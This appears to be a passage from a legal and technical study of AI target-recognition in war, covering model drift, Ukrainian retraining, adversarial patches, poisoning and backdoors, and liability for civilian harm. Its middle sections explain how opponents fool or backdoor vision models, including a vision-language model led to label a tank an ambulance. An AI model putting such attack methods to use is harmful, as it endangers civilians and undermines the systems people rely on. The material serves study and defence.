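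Holland Michel gave Popular Science the example of a reconnaissance drone that wrongly rates an area as very unlikely to contain civilians. The soldiers acting on that rating would not necessarily know it was wrong, and in a fast-moving fight they might not have time to check it. If tests had shown that the camera confused trees with people, they could have watched for that mistake, but if the error never appeared in testing, they might have no reason to suspect it until after they had fired.

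### What a drift alarm can detect

A drift alarm does not need ground truth because it compares recent inputs with earlier ones. Engineers measure a feature, such as brightness, in each of a set of images from when they tested the model. Software measures the same feature in recent images from the field and sounds an alarm if the two sets differ by more than chance would explain.

One common method is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which Steier, Van Hegewald and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*, recommend for detecting distribution shift in cybersecurity data. It finds the largest gap between two cumulative curves:

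*D* = max over *v* of | *F*(test, *v*) − *F*(now, *v*) |

Here *F* is the share of images in which the feature has a value of *v* or less. With 200 images in each set, a gap above about 0.14 would occur by chance in about one comparison in twenty. Suppose 25% of the June images were brighter than a certain level, and 70% of the images taken after the first snow are. The gap is at least 0.45, so the alarm sounds.

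If the software makes this comparison every hour, it will also raise about one false alarm a day, and a crew may soon learn to ignore it. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but make real changes harder to detect. A change that affects few images is especially easy to miss, even though the attacker may be relying on the model for those images. If repainted trucks appear in 2% of frames, they can widen the gap by at most 0.02, and engineers would need more than 9,000 images in each set to distinguish that from chance.

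An alarm can also track the model's outputs. When people return to the town, the number of person detections per frame will probably rise, even if the model misses some of them. That rise would set off the alarm, but someone would still have to check whether the extra detections were people or errors.

Such an alarm cannot detect a change of meaning, because the grain lorry looks the same in November as it did in June. *Detection of unknown unknowns in autonomous systems* identifies a similar weakness in alarms that monitor streams of sensor readings. A system's behaviour can change while its data still look normal, and methods that search for distribution shift are poorly suited to finding this. Most datasets researchers use to test these alarms contain faults that do look different, so a good score is weak evidence that an alarm will detect faults that look normal. The study did not test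 images, but any alarm that only compares inputs has the same limitation.

Another approach is to give the model an expiry date. Steier and colleagues recommend dividing a dataset into segments to estimate how quickly performance decays, and so how long a system can be used before it needs complete retraining. For example, engineers might train a model on January's data and find that it is right 90% of the time in February, 87% in March and 84% in April. If the army requires 80% and accuracy keeps falling at this rate, it should replace the model before June.

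This method measures errors directly, so it can detect any form of drift, including a change of meaning, if the later data are labelled correctly. The expiry date it produces is valid only if future decay resembles past decay. An opponent who requisitions lorries overnight, for example, can make the model unreliable long before that date.

### How often Ukraine retrains its models, and on what

Much of the public evidence on wartime retraining comes from Ukraine, but most of that evidence is from people who build, buy or promote the systems. CSIS, drawing on interviews with officials and manufacturers, reports that Ukrainian engineers frequently retrain target-recognition models on new operational data, but doesn't specify whether "frequently" means every week or every few months.

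The team behind Zvook, a network of microphones that detects drones and missiles, needs about a week to collect enough recordings of a new type of drone. It can then train the model and update every station remotely. Labelling images can take longer. Root Nation's *How 19-Year-Old Ukrainian Is Developing Computer Vision System for FPV Drones* describes a developer who spent two weeks drawing and checking bounding boxes for a single project. One of his five classes combined civilian and military vehicles, so the model would not distinguish between them and somebody else would have to.

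The Avengers team built a large shared dataset, with labelling rules that cover resolution and seasonal variation. It checks models against a separate set of images, which shows tanks in different colours, under camouflage, in bushes and behind anti-drone nets. The team and outside developers use the shared dataset to train many small models for particular cameras and drones, which they can update faster than one large model. Other companies start from open-source data, including ZIR, which used it to train the software for its drone target-recognition kit. CSIS lists civilian cars among the "target types" this software can identify.

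In March 2026, Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* reported that Ukraine was opening its collection of combat data to allies. The defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, described millions of labelled frames from tens of thousands of combat flights, with constant updates. Britain was considering using the data for target identification by August, according to Rozouvan's *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification* (2026). Militarnyi's *Russia Gives Drone Developers Access to a Large Video Dataset* reports that Russia's defence ministry has set up its own service to give drone developers combat data.

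The most specific claim about performance comes from Ukraine's defence ministry, which says in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s new AI platform trains weapons on five million frames* that a system trained on Avengers data analyses more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and detects about 70% of enemy targets, day and night. That percentage depends on how many targets the system missed, but the article's account of the claim does not explain how those were counted. The figure also does not show how often the system flags civilian vehicles, or whether its accuracy falls between updates.

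More than a dozen developers, drone makers and military insiders told Euromaidan Press that battlefield data vary greatly in quality. One developer, identified as "Walrus", who builds drones for the National Guard, said the difficulty was getting enough properly labelled and cleaned data. He called this and training the most expensive and time-consuming parts of the work. Another, "Jack", said that tracking requires separate training and evaluation for thermal cameras at night and ordinary cameras in daylight. A single change of camouflage could therefore require several rounds of retraining.

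Independent assessments are fewer and more sceptical. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) found that neither side was using AI drones at scale in early June 2025, and that drones with machine-learning functions still needed people to modify and train their models for new or complex environments. It also describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested machine vision for almost two years called the technology "raw" and said that the cameras on small attack drones could not recognise targets at 500 metres. The lock-on range claimed for ZIR is twice that. The manufacturer's account deserves some weight because a drone maker gains little by criticising the technology.

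The institute's finding about scale is now dated. Teslova (2026), in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*, reports that by May 2026 Hornet drones that find and track targets themselves had attacked supply vehicles. Nick Brown, a weapons expert at Janes, said that Ukraine could launch hundreds of them at an area more than 100 miles away, and that developers had trained the system on thousands of hours of footage of Russian military equipment from throughout the war.

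Wider use shows that commanders find the drones effective, but not that the models stay accurate about civilians. Supply vehicles are also the targets whose appearance is most likely to stop indicating military use, because armies and traders use similar lorries. More footage of Russian equipment would not help a model to recognise a civilian lorry that looks the same. These accounts include no independent measurement of how long a model stays accurate, or of whether retraining makes it better at recognising the people near its targets.

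### Keeping the old model or fielding a new one

Retraining restores accuracy by changing the model's parameters, so the test results for the old version no longer apply to the one in use. An army must therefore choose between a tested model that has become less accurate and a retrained one whose errors it has not yet measured.

The new version can be worse at something nobody meant to change. Suppose the opponent repaints its trucks and engineers retrain the model on recent footage from the front. These figures are invented:

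| Model | Army trucks detected | People detected |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, as tested | 90% | 90% |
| Old model, after the repainting | 60% | 90% |
| Retrained model, after the repainting | 88% | 75% |

The engineers retrained the model to detect trucks again, and it now does so at a rate the army celebrates. But most civilians had left the front, so the new footage showed few of them, and labellers in a hurry drew boxes only around vehicles. Training treats anything without a box as background, so every unlabelled person trained the model to treat people as background. It now misses two and a half times as many people as it did before.

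This risk is realistic when armies choose data for its military value. In UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine's Exclusive War Data Trains AI*, Yurii Myronenko, inspector general at Ukraine's defence ministry, says priority goes to data directly relevant to combat operations. Such footage will probably show many armoured vehicles and few markets.

Testing every version before release would reveal the loss, but if tests last four weeks and the opponent repaints its vehicles every three, an approved model will always be out of date. Humphreys expects this kind of cycle. Engineers would need thousands of images of striped vehicles to retrain the classifier, and the opponent could then change the stripes, so they would have to start again.

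Using a separate small model for each environment limits the damage from a bad update, since engineers can replace the model for snow without changing the one for summer. But it also requires more testing, because ten models updated every month result in 120 new versions a year. A significant change may also require the state to repeat its legal review.

One compromise is to keep a standard set of test images, including crowds and children, and reject any update that performs worse on them. This takes hours instead of weeks, and the Avengers team's separate image set could be used if it included enough civilians. Engineers would still have to add new images, or the test would only measure how well the model performed in past conditions. Until fuller tests were complete, the army could use a new version only to suggest places for an analyst to look.

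All this concerns frozen models, whose parameters stay fixed between updates. Every copy of a frozen model gives the same output for the same image, so engineers can test it beforehand and rerun it after an incident. A model that learns while in use adjusts its own parameters as it processes new scenes. It might adapt to a change of season without waiting for engineers, but after the first adjustment it is no longer the version that was approved, and two munitions that flew over different towns would no longer carry the same model. Missing ground truth is also a worse problem for such a model, because if it learns from its own labels, a lorry it has wrongly flagged becomes a training example for flagging the next one.

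CSIS writes that machine-learning models can learn from each operation, but that the systems on Ukrainian drones are still limited to basic recognition and tracking. The updates it describes come from engineers. The Institute for the Study of War likewise says that these drones cannot adapt to battlefield conditions without human fine-tuning. The models in use therefore appear to stay mostly fixed between updates, though a remote update can replace one overnight without the commander noticing a change on the screen.

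### When a commander should have known

Under the reasonable-person test from the Galić case, whether a commander should have known that a model had drifted depends on what changed and who could have noticed.

A commander can foresee that a model will drift without foreseeing how, even though Holland Michel, quoted in UNIDIR's announcement of *Known Unknowns*, calls the failures of autonomous systems "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". In November, the commander may not know what colour the opponent's trucks are, but can know that the model was tested in June. Anneken and colleagues, whose white paper comes partly from a company that sells military sensors, accept that unfamiliar types of vessel can appear at any time. They also summarise British defence principles that call for monitoring throughout deployment. After such warnings from inside the industry, a commander could hardly claim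 to be surprised that an old error rate had become unreliable.

A commander should usually notice a change in how often civilians are present before the engineers do. Buses are running, the school has reopened, and there is a market beside the road, so anyone can see without understanding the software that the assumption of an empty town no longer holds. A commander who still gave a "clear" result the same weight as in June would fail the test even if the model worked exactly as its developers promised.

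Intelligence about the opponent is the important evidence of a change of meaning. If staff have reported that the opposing army is taking grain lorries, the commander should doubt the model's label for every lorry of that make. If the army took the first lorries last night and nobody could reasonably have found out, the commander's mistake may be one that any reasonable person would have made. When the inputs change, a drift alarm or the weather may give the first warning. A commander who ignored both and made no other check would have a weak defence. If the doubt is about who is using the lorries, it is also a weak defence that the alarm did not sound, because it could not have detected that.

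Before an operation begins, a commander can ask for dated facts that help show whether a model's tests are out of date. *From Reliability to Fit*, a US Army War College publication, lists such facts among the grounds for trusting software that describes the current situation in areas such as targeting. They include where the data came from, how developers validated the model, and how it performs in different contexts. The strongest objection to relying on a commander's judgement is that it expects too much of someone in a battle. Maaike Verbruggen, a researcher quoted by Popular Science, asks how soldiers can assess a recommendation when they have no idea why the machine made it. That is a serious problem for judging a single output, but much less so for judging whether a test is out of date.

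*Fighting with Data* (2026), a study for the US Army, says the central challenge of such systems is deciding when commanders should trust machine-supported conclusions. That depends partly on what their own organisation tells them. If engineers knew that the June figures had expired and did not pass this on, the commander may have acted reasonably on the information available, and the failure lies elsewhere in the army. The law sets no maximum age for a test result, but Boulanin and colleagues conclude that using a weapon whose effects nobody can sufficiently foresee would most likely be unlawful, and they urge states to spell out what users need to know.

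## Adversarial attacks, in which the opponent chooses the error

Snow, repainted lorries and returning families can make a perception model unreliable even if nobody is trying to deceive it. An opponent can also search for a change to the scene, or to the model's training data, that produces the error they want.

### Access to the scene, the training data or both

An opponent can manipulate a model's inputs by altering what the camera records. A pattern on a tarpaulin might push the score for "military truck" below the threshold, although anyone watching the footage would still see an army truck. The legal scholar Kwik (2024) points out in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* that this kind of attack requires no access to the system. The opponent only needs to control something in the scene, such as its own truck.

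The opponent has to find out which pattern will work. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts attacks by how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model and can calculate how each pixel affects the score. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit images and look at the outputs, but recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 attempts. An opponent who can't submit images can train a substitute model, design a pattern against it and hope that the pattern also works on the real one. The opponent might also recover the real model from a munition that failed to explode.

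Poisoning happens earlier, while developers are still collecting images and training the model. The opponent needs influence over some of the data, which can be easier to get than it sounds. Kwik notes that an opponent can leave tampered images on the internet for careless developers to collect, and that even the Pentagon has used gig-economy workers to label data for drones. Frequent retraining, the usual answer to drift, gives the opponent more chances to poison the model, because footage from the front shows scenes that the opponent has partly arranged. Vassilev and colleagues describe a similar weakness in software that detects attacks on industrial plants. Engineers often retrain it on data from the plant's operation, so an attacker can imitate a corrupted sensor during retraining, and the software will then miss a real attack.

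Crude poisoning lowers overall accuracy, and ordinary tests usually reveal it. Targeted poisoning changes the output for only a few chosen cases, so it barely affects the average test score.

A backdoor combines poisoned training data with a manipulated scene. Suppose some of the training images show army trucks with a yellow drum on the roof, labelled "bus". The model learns to recognise ordinary army trucks correctly, but it labels any truck with a yellow drum as a bus. In one experiment that Kwik cites, a single pixel added in the corner of a picture made a classifier label any number as 8. An opponent that has influenced the training data can cause the error at will, in every munition that carries the model, by putting the trigger (here, the drum) in front of the camera. An army's acceptance tests will not reveal the backdoor unless the test images include the trigger.

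### Why average accuracy gives no guarantee

Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce the loss. An opponent who manipulates inputs does the reverse. It keeps the parameters fixed and searches for the change to the scene that increases the loss most:

choose *d* in *D* to maximise loss(*f*(*x* + *d*), *y*)

Here *f* is the model, *x* is the scene, *y* is the correct label, *d* is a change to the scene, and *D* is the set of changes the opponent can make.

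Suppose the opponent can choose from 1,000 tarpaulin patterns and, for any given truck, ten of them make the model miss it. Testers who pick patterns at random will find that the model misses 1% of trucks, but an opponent who can find one of the ten for each truck will make it miss every truck. Even if engineers reduced the ten bad patterns to one, an opponent who found that one could still hide the truck. Average accuracy therefore sets no upper limit on the error rate under attack, so the commander in the earlier example could not rule out that an opponent would raise the tested miss rate of 8% to 100%.

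In the field, the opponent also has to choose the pattern before it knows where the camera will be. A pattern that hides the truck from directly overhead may fail from the side, or in the evening light. The opponent must therefore look for one that works well on average over many views:

choose *d* in *D* to maximise the average over views *v* of loss(*f*(*v*(*x* + *d*)), *y*)

Hiding an object from a detector is a much harder problem, and video makes it harder still. If frames were independent, a pattern that hid a truck in 90% of them would have only a 4% chance of hiding it for 30 frames in a row. Successive frames are very similar, so the true chance is higher. But a weapon that needs only one detection to attack is still difficult to hide from. It is also easy to provoke, because a single false detection is enough to trigger an attack.

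### What the opponent gains from each kind of error

Kwik groups these attacks into strategies according to their military purpose. The table applies them to the proportionality comparison.

| Opponent's purpose | What the model reports | Effect on the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Draw fire onto the deployer's own forces | Friendly tanks as enemy tanks | A military loss looks like an advantage |
| Draw fire onto civilians | Civilians as fighters | Advantage overstated, expected harm understated |
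| Draw fire onto anything else | Trees, barrels or buses as targets | Advantage overstated, and harm depends on what the weapon hits |
| Hide troops | Nothing | Advantage understated |
| Pass troops off as civilians | Soldiers as civilians | Advantage understated, expected harm overstated |
| Make the deployer cancel a lawful strike | Civilians who are absent | Expected harm overstated |
| Lower accuracy in general | Errors of every kind | Both terms unreliable |

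Attacks that draw fire onto civilians distort the proportionality comparison most. Kwik imagines an opponent who hands out bags at a market, printed with a pattern that makes a perimeter defence turret fire on the people carrying them. Suppose five of the fourteen civilians near the truck carry such bags. The model classifies those five as fighters, so their deaths are counted as military advantage instead of expected civilian harm. The error about the five is mainly a matter of distinction, but it also corrupts the proportionality judgement about the other nine, because the commander weighs their deaths against an advantage that is partly imaginary.

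The opponent may only want the deployer to waste munitions, and not care whether they hit a civilian bus or a tree. Kwik compares this to the false intelligence that Britain passed to Germany in the Second World War, which led German forces to bomb civilian neighbourhoods by mistake. Civilians in the path of the diverted fire face the same danger whether the opponent is indifferent or means to harm them, but who answers for the deception depends partly on how far the law distinguishes between the two.

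Hiding civilians from the model, as in the earlier numerical example, serves the same purpose as the bags but leaves the advantage untouched.

Strategies that stop the deployer from firing are usually harmless to civilians in a single strike, but they may put civilians at greater risk in later ones. A commander who learns that the system has been labelling soldiers as civilians has reason to give the label "civilian" less weight, even when it is correct. Engineers may also lower the model's threshold for identifying military targets to find the hidden ones, which makes it flag more civilian vehicles too.

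An opponent who can make a model detect civilians who aren't there can exploit the casualty limits that Schmitt and Thurnher defended. If the software may accept at most one civilian death in a strike on an ammunition truck, the opponent can protect the truck by making the model detect two or three people beside it. With a limit of thirty, the opponent would have to fake more than thirty people. The lower an army sets its limit to protect real civilians, the fewer false detections an opponent needs to prevent a strike, but raising the limit in response would put real civilians at greater risk.

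According to Kwik, the strategies become harder as they become more specific. To hide soldiers, the opponent needs the model to assign any label other than "soldier", and it will often never know which one the model assigned. To produce phantom civilians, it needs one particular label in one particular place. Lowering accuracy in general is easiest, and can be enough for an opponent that wants the deployer to lose faith in a system and withdraw it. If the deployer does not notice the loss of accuracy, it will keep using the system without knowing its new error rates.

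### From a plastic turtle to overhead cameras

The best-known physical demonstration dates from 2017, when researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology 3D-printed a turtle with a specially designed surface pattern. A person would see a turtle, but Google's image classifier labelled photographs of it as a rifle with about 90% confidence and, as Kwik recounts, did so even when the researchers rotated and flipped it. The attack therefore worked from different angles, at least at close range and against a classifier that only had to name one object. Two years later, the Chinese company Tencent hid a pattern in a broadcast on a roadside television screen, and passing Tesla cars switched on their windscreen wipers.

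An overhead camera is harder to fool because the object is small, the air may be hazy, and the model has to locate the object as well as name it. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) tested printed patches on a detector trained to find cars from above. They had full knowledge of the detector and used a computer to adjust each patch to lower the detector's "objectness" score, which is its confidence that a box contains any object. They also constrained the patches to have printable colours and a smooth pattern.

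Woo and Lee compared three arrangements of adversarial patches: a sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the car's roof; three strips on the ground around the car, each 3.2 metres long and 20 centimetres wide; and two such strips, one on each side. In computer tests, the three strips were the most effective, reducing the objectness score by an average of 85.5%. Outdoors, the roof sheet did better because it stayed visible to the camera. It cut the score to between 0.197 and 0.343 of its normal value, so a car that would normally score 0.9 would score roughly 0.18 to 0.31, below the thresholds in the earlier examples. Woo and Lee also simulated weather while designing the patches, to make them more robust, but this did not necessarily help.

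This is good evidence that a large printed sheet can hide a car from YOLOv3, a detector designed in 2018. The experiment does not show whether the same sheet would work on a newer model or on one the attacker had never seen. An army that ran only digital tests would also have prepared for the strips, although the roof sheet worked better outdoors.

Earlier trials differ in their findings on how serious the threat is. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021) found that patches on and beside a car could deceive an aerial detector. It called such attacks a realistic threat, although their effect depended on lighting, weather, season and distance. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022) tested printed patches in desert scenes, under conditions it considered more challenging, and found them "entirely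 ineffective". It concluded that the real-world danger may be overstated. The trials differed in setting, and a patch that fails in one desert could still work in a car park. Together, they suggest that physical patches can deceive overhead detectors, but that an opponent could not rely on one without testing it in conditions close to those of the attack.

The newest work concerns vision-language models, which can describe scenes in words. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) got such a model to describe a tank as an ambulance by making small changes to the image. The attack uses only the vision encoder, the part of the model that converts pictures into numbers, which greatly reduces the computation needed. It worked on several open-source models, so an army that built its system on a publicly available encoder might give an opponent most of what they need for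 an attack. However, the attack altered the image itself, so to use it in war, an opponent would have to get into the data link between the camera and the model or find a way to reproduce the change on a real tank.

An attacker can use light to interfere with a camera without touching the data link. *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (2026) reports that triangular patches of light shone onto scenes significantly degraded the models' performance in digital and physical tests. Munitions and small drones need models that are small enough to run on board and can locate objects as well as identify them. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (October 2026) notes that earlier physical tests of this ability covered only conventional detectors, and sets out to test small vision-language models too. The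 fact that fewer people have attacked a newer kind of model is not evidence that it is safer.

Almost all of this evidence comes from attackers in a favourable position. DARPA's *Sharpening AI Warfighting Advantage on the Battlefield* (2025), an article from the Pentagon's advanced research agency, says that researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks in laboratory conditions, with complete control of the data and access to the AI's inner workings. An opponent in a war has neither, unless it captures the model. According to Vassilev and colleagues, how well an attack transfers to an unknown model depends on how vulnerable that model is and how complex the attacker's substitute model is. An army can't measure the complexity of an opponent's substitute, so it can't reliably estimate how often a pattern designed on another model would deceive its own weapons.

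### Tyres on bombers

The most famous battlefield example is Russia's placing of car tyres on its bombers, which no one has shown to involve any computation. In 2023, satellite images of Engels-2, a Russian air base some 300 miles from Ukraine, showed bombers with tyres laid across their wings. DroneXL (2024), citing the Barents Observer, reported that by October 2024 Tu-95MS bombers at Olenya, a base inside the Arctic Circle, had up to 20 tyres on each wing.

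Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, said at a public discussion in September 2024 that if you look for an aircraft from above and someone puts tyres on its wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". The Defense Post's *Russia Covering Warplanes With Tires to Confuse Ukraine Missiles* (2024) and The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* both linked her remark to weapons that match sensor images against stored pictures of a target. The War Zone presented her remark as official confirmation that Russia was using the tyres to confuse these weapons.

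Moore's words support less than that. She was giving an example of how vision models fail, and she named no weapon that the tyres had defeated. The War Zone's explanation is still plausible. At about the time the tyres appeared, Ukraine was receiving or adapting cruise missiles that find their targets with infrared cameras, and tyres would change an aircraft's outline in an infrared image. Other observers thought the tyres were meant to give some physical protection against drones. Nobody has published figures on how often such missiles missed aircraft with and without tyres, which would be needed to settle the matter.

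Russia has also painted silhouettes of bombers on the tarmac at Engels-2, and the shape of a submarine, with a false sail on top, at a naval base. According to The War Zone, Ukraine has used physical decoys even more than Russia has. Like the striped vehicles that Humphreys described, these measures are meant to confuse a camera by changing an object's appearance, and an army can apply them with paint and old tyres.

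A painted bomber mainly distorts the estimate of military advantage, because striking it gains nothing. On an air base, the strike will probably kill no civilians either. The danger to civilians depends on where the opponent puts the decoy and on what the weapon does when it can't find a match. A missile that flies on to its original coordinates will still land on the airfield, but one that looks for the next best match might find one somewhere else. A decoy truck beside the market would draw a strike that had no military value and could kill shoppers.

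Moore was mainly concerned about the race between disguise and retraining that Humphreys expects. She wanted soldiers who notice the tyres to be able to label new images themselves and have the model retrained quickly, because an army that needs six months to respond may face a different trick the next day.

No comparable evidence exists for computer-optimised patterns. DARPA's *SABER*, which describes a programme to test military AI against attack, states that nobody has demonstrated the "theoretical" attacks in operational settings, and that the security risks of AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown". An army that knew of such an attack might keep it secret, and a crew whose weapon missed a truck would have no obvious way to tell that a pattern was the cause. So the lack of public cases is weak evidence that such attacks don't happen, though it suggests that they are not yet common.

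### Defences and what they cost

Researchers have tried for more than a decade to defend models against manipulated inputs, but many of their defences have failed under serious attack. Vassilev and colleagues record that one team bypassed 10 methods for detecting manipulated images, and another defeated 13 proposed defences. A typical mistake is to test a defence only against known attacks. The proper test is an adaptive attack, designed to get round the defence by someone who knows how it works.

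NIST's taxonomy lists three kinds of defence that have held up better. Adversarial training adds manipulated images to the training data with their correct labels, so that the model learns to ignore the manipulation. Randomised smoothing runs the model on many copies of an image, each with random noise added, and takes the most common output. This guarantees mathematically that no change below a certain size can alter the result. Formal verification is an attempt to prove a similar property directly from the model's structure, but the calculations are too demanding for large models.

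Smoothing would appeal most to a lawyer, because its guarantee would replace an unknown error rate with a known limit. But the guarantee covers only some images, and only changes up to a certain total size. It therefore protects better against faint changes across an entire image than against a brightly printed sheet covering a truck's roof, which would probably far exceed that size.

Adversarial training usually makes a model less accurate on images that nobody has manipulated, which makes proportionality judgements based on those images less reliable. Suppose a standard model misses 10% of people in ordinary scenes and 90% of those an opponent has tried to hide, while a hardened model misses 20% and 40%. The hardened model misses fewer people overall only if the opponent hides people in more than one scene in six. With no deception under way at the market road, the army would overlook twice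 as many shoppers if it used the hardened model. The army cannot settle the choice by counting past attacks, because an opponent will attack more often if it knows that the army has fielded the standard model.

Engineers can defend against backdoors by removing suspicious images from the training data, trying to reconstruct the trigger, or inspecting the finished model, but these defences have weaknesses. Vassilev and colleagues explain that cleaning the data works best when the opponent has poisoned a lot of it, and that the other methods generally assume a trigger with a fixed pattern. Some backdoors survive when engineers retrain the last layers of a model on clean images, so an army that adapts a public model with its own carefully chosen photographs could inherit somebody else's backdoor. One line of research shows that, without assumptions about the attack, a backdoor, such as a yellow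 drum that makes the model report a bus, is indistinguishable from a natural feature of the data, such as the muddy track under the army trucks.

DARPA has approached the problem in two stages. Its programme Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) developed defences. DARPA's *GARD* says that attacks were requiring less and less knowledge of the target while growing stronger against countermeasures. The agency's budget documents called existing defences "brittle" because their developers had concentrated on individual attack methods. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reports that the programme was due to end in fiscal year 2024, after DARPA had passed some of its tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office and released others as open source. Matt Turek, a senior DARPA official, called the defences state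 of the art. State-of-the-art defences in this field can still fail often, and the announcement gave no figures for how these performed on a weapon.

DARPA's SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) began from the admission that nobody knew how vulnerable fielded systems were. It is building a red team, which plays the opponent and attacks real equipment. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes a plan of about two years, with one set of exercises on self-driving ground vehicles and another on drones. Nathaniel Bastian, who manages the programme, says earlier work concentrated too much on the model. An opponent can also attack the sensors, the data links and the surroundings, and DARPA quotes him as saying researchers have not fully explored how an opponent could combine these attacks.

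The programme is designed to address gaps in the laboratory evidence. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) tells applicants that the red team will receive different amounts of information about the systems, to show how much an attacker's knowledge matters. The team must also consider effects on several sensors, including colour cameras, thermal cameras and lidar, which measures distance with lasers. A patch that hides a truck from a colour camera may not hide the heat of its engine, so a second kind of sensor is a promising but unproven defence. Vassilev and colleagues cite some studies in which models that combine different kinds of data resisted attack better, and others in which attackers fooled such models by manipulating all the inputs at once.

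Results may take some time. In May 2026, the American software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks for SABER and take part in its field tests. An army that fields a perception model before those tests finish will know how the model performs on ordinary images but not against a capable opponent.

### Whether cheap deception matters more

Armies should arguably worry less about computed patterns than about inflatable aircraft and radio jammers. Printed patches were useless in the desert trial, and the known battlefield tricks use paint and tyres. Criminals also seem to prefer simple methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, made by cropping, masking or blurring images, with no sign of mathematical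 optimisation. A military opponent with a limited budget would probably choose simple methods too.

This is probably right as a description of present practice, but it is less reassuring for a commander than it seems, because crude deception also lets the opponent choose the error. An army that puts tyres on some aircraft, watches which ones the drones hit and then tries something else is searching for a weakness by trial and error. It may manage only a few dozen attempts where a computer could make a thousand, and it may lose an aircraft each time it fails. But the resulting error rate can still be far worse than the model's average, and the deployer's tests will not have predicted it.

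Crude methods can also achieve most of the purposes in the table. A tarpaulin can hide troops, a decoy parked near a bus stop can draw fire towards civilians, and mannequins could create the phantom shoppers. But crude methods can't easily change the label a system gives an object without changing what a person sees, as the turtle did, or switch on an error across a whole fleet, as a backdoor could.

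Jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its operator or blocks satellite navigation, rather than deceiving the perception model. The War Zone notes, however, that missiles guided by image matching are immune to radio jamming. In Ukraine, losing the link has been a strong reason to give drones more autonomy. The more effective jamming becomes, the more an army depends on its perception models, and the more an opponent gains by deceiving them. If the opponent both deceives the model and jams the link, the commander may learn of the error but be unable to cancel the strike.

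Crude and computed deception differ in whether they also fool people. A row of mannequins beside the truck may fool an officer watching the video as well as the model, so a reasonable person could make the same mistake. A pattern that makes the model label shoppers as fighters would not fool the officer, who would see people carrying bags. But the officer has a chance to catch the error only if the screen shows the video and not just the model's labels and counts.

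## Who answers for civilian harm when an opponent has deceived the model

Suppose the opponent tries Kwik's trick with the patterned bags at the market, and the munition's perception model mistakes the bags for rifles. The deployer's commander has set the munition to attack armed fighters as well as trucks. It strikes five people carrying the bags, killing them and six other shoppers. The commander did not mean to attack civilians, and the opponent deceived the model without firing a weapon.

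The duty to assess proportionality falls on whoever plans or decides on an attack, but each side can claim that the other launched it. Kwik points out that an opponent whose deception does not count as an attack need not consider whether the resulting civilian harm would be excessive.

Article 49(1) of Additional Protocol I defines an attack as an act of violence "against the adversary", whether in offence or defence. Handing out bags is not violent in itself. But according to the Cyber Law Toolkit's *Scenario 27*, a worked legal case about missiles redirected in flight, lawyers widely accept that a cyber operation is an attack if it can reasonably be expected to cause death, injury or destruction. Several states, including Denmark, Norway and the United States, also count foreseeable indirect harm, such as the deaths of hospital patients after a hacker cuts off the electricity. By analogy,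 handing out the bags could be an attack because it causes someone else's weapon to kill people.

### Deception as a lawful ruse

The law allows armies to deceive each other. Additional Protocol I lists camouflage, decoys and misinformation among the lawful ruses of war, and the Harvard manual on air and missile warfare includes false optical signals. Kwik starts from this rule when analysing patterns that fool a model. A bomb that misses because of enemy misdirection is still part of an attack by the side that dropped it. By the same reasoning, the deployer remains the attacker when a deceived model causes a munition to strike civilians. The commander who activates the munition must assess proportionality beforehand and allow for tricks that a reasonable commander would foresee.

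This view fits most battlefield deception. If a missile fails to recognise a bomber with tyres on its wings and hits something else, few people would say that the crew who laid out the tyres had attacked whatever the missile hit. Kwik notes that no one would excuse a tank crew that obeyed an enemy radio message telling it to fire on friendly forces. The bags are a harder case because the commander may have no way of noticing the pattern, while the opponent knows whom the munition will shoot.

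### From full control to a parry

The Oslo Manual, published by a group of experts in 2020, restates selected topics in the law of armed conflict. It isn't binding, but it is the most detailed guidance available on weapons that an opponent takes over. Under Rule 45, a person who "wrests control" of a weapon system assumes responsibility for its later use, according to the degree and duration of that control. A hacker who steers a munition into a market is therefore responsible for the strike.

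Someone who hands out bags has much less control than that. The commentary on the rule distinguishes three kinds of partial control, which Kwik sets out as follows:

- The opponent knowingly or intentionally makes the weapon fire at a target, or a category of targets, of its choice. Responsibility passes to the opponent.
- The opponent intends the weapon to attack civilians or other protected people and objects, or to strike indiscriminately. Responsibility again passes to the opponent.
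- The opponent foreseeably makes the deployer's attacks indiscriminate. It may then breach its duties to take constant care and to protect civilians against the effects of attacks, but the duties of an attacker appear to stay with the deployer.

Kwik takes the last of these to cover an opponent who foresees indiscriminate fire without intending it. That is the most sensible reading, but the commentary is loosely drafted, and at this point it refers back to circumstances where the opponent does intend such fire.

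Kwik quotes William Boothby, a former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, who uses "parry" for interference that redirects violence "away from its intended object". An opponent who parries does not take on an attacker's duties, because they aren't trying to use the munition as their own weapon. Deciding what the munition will hit goes beyond a parry.

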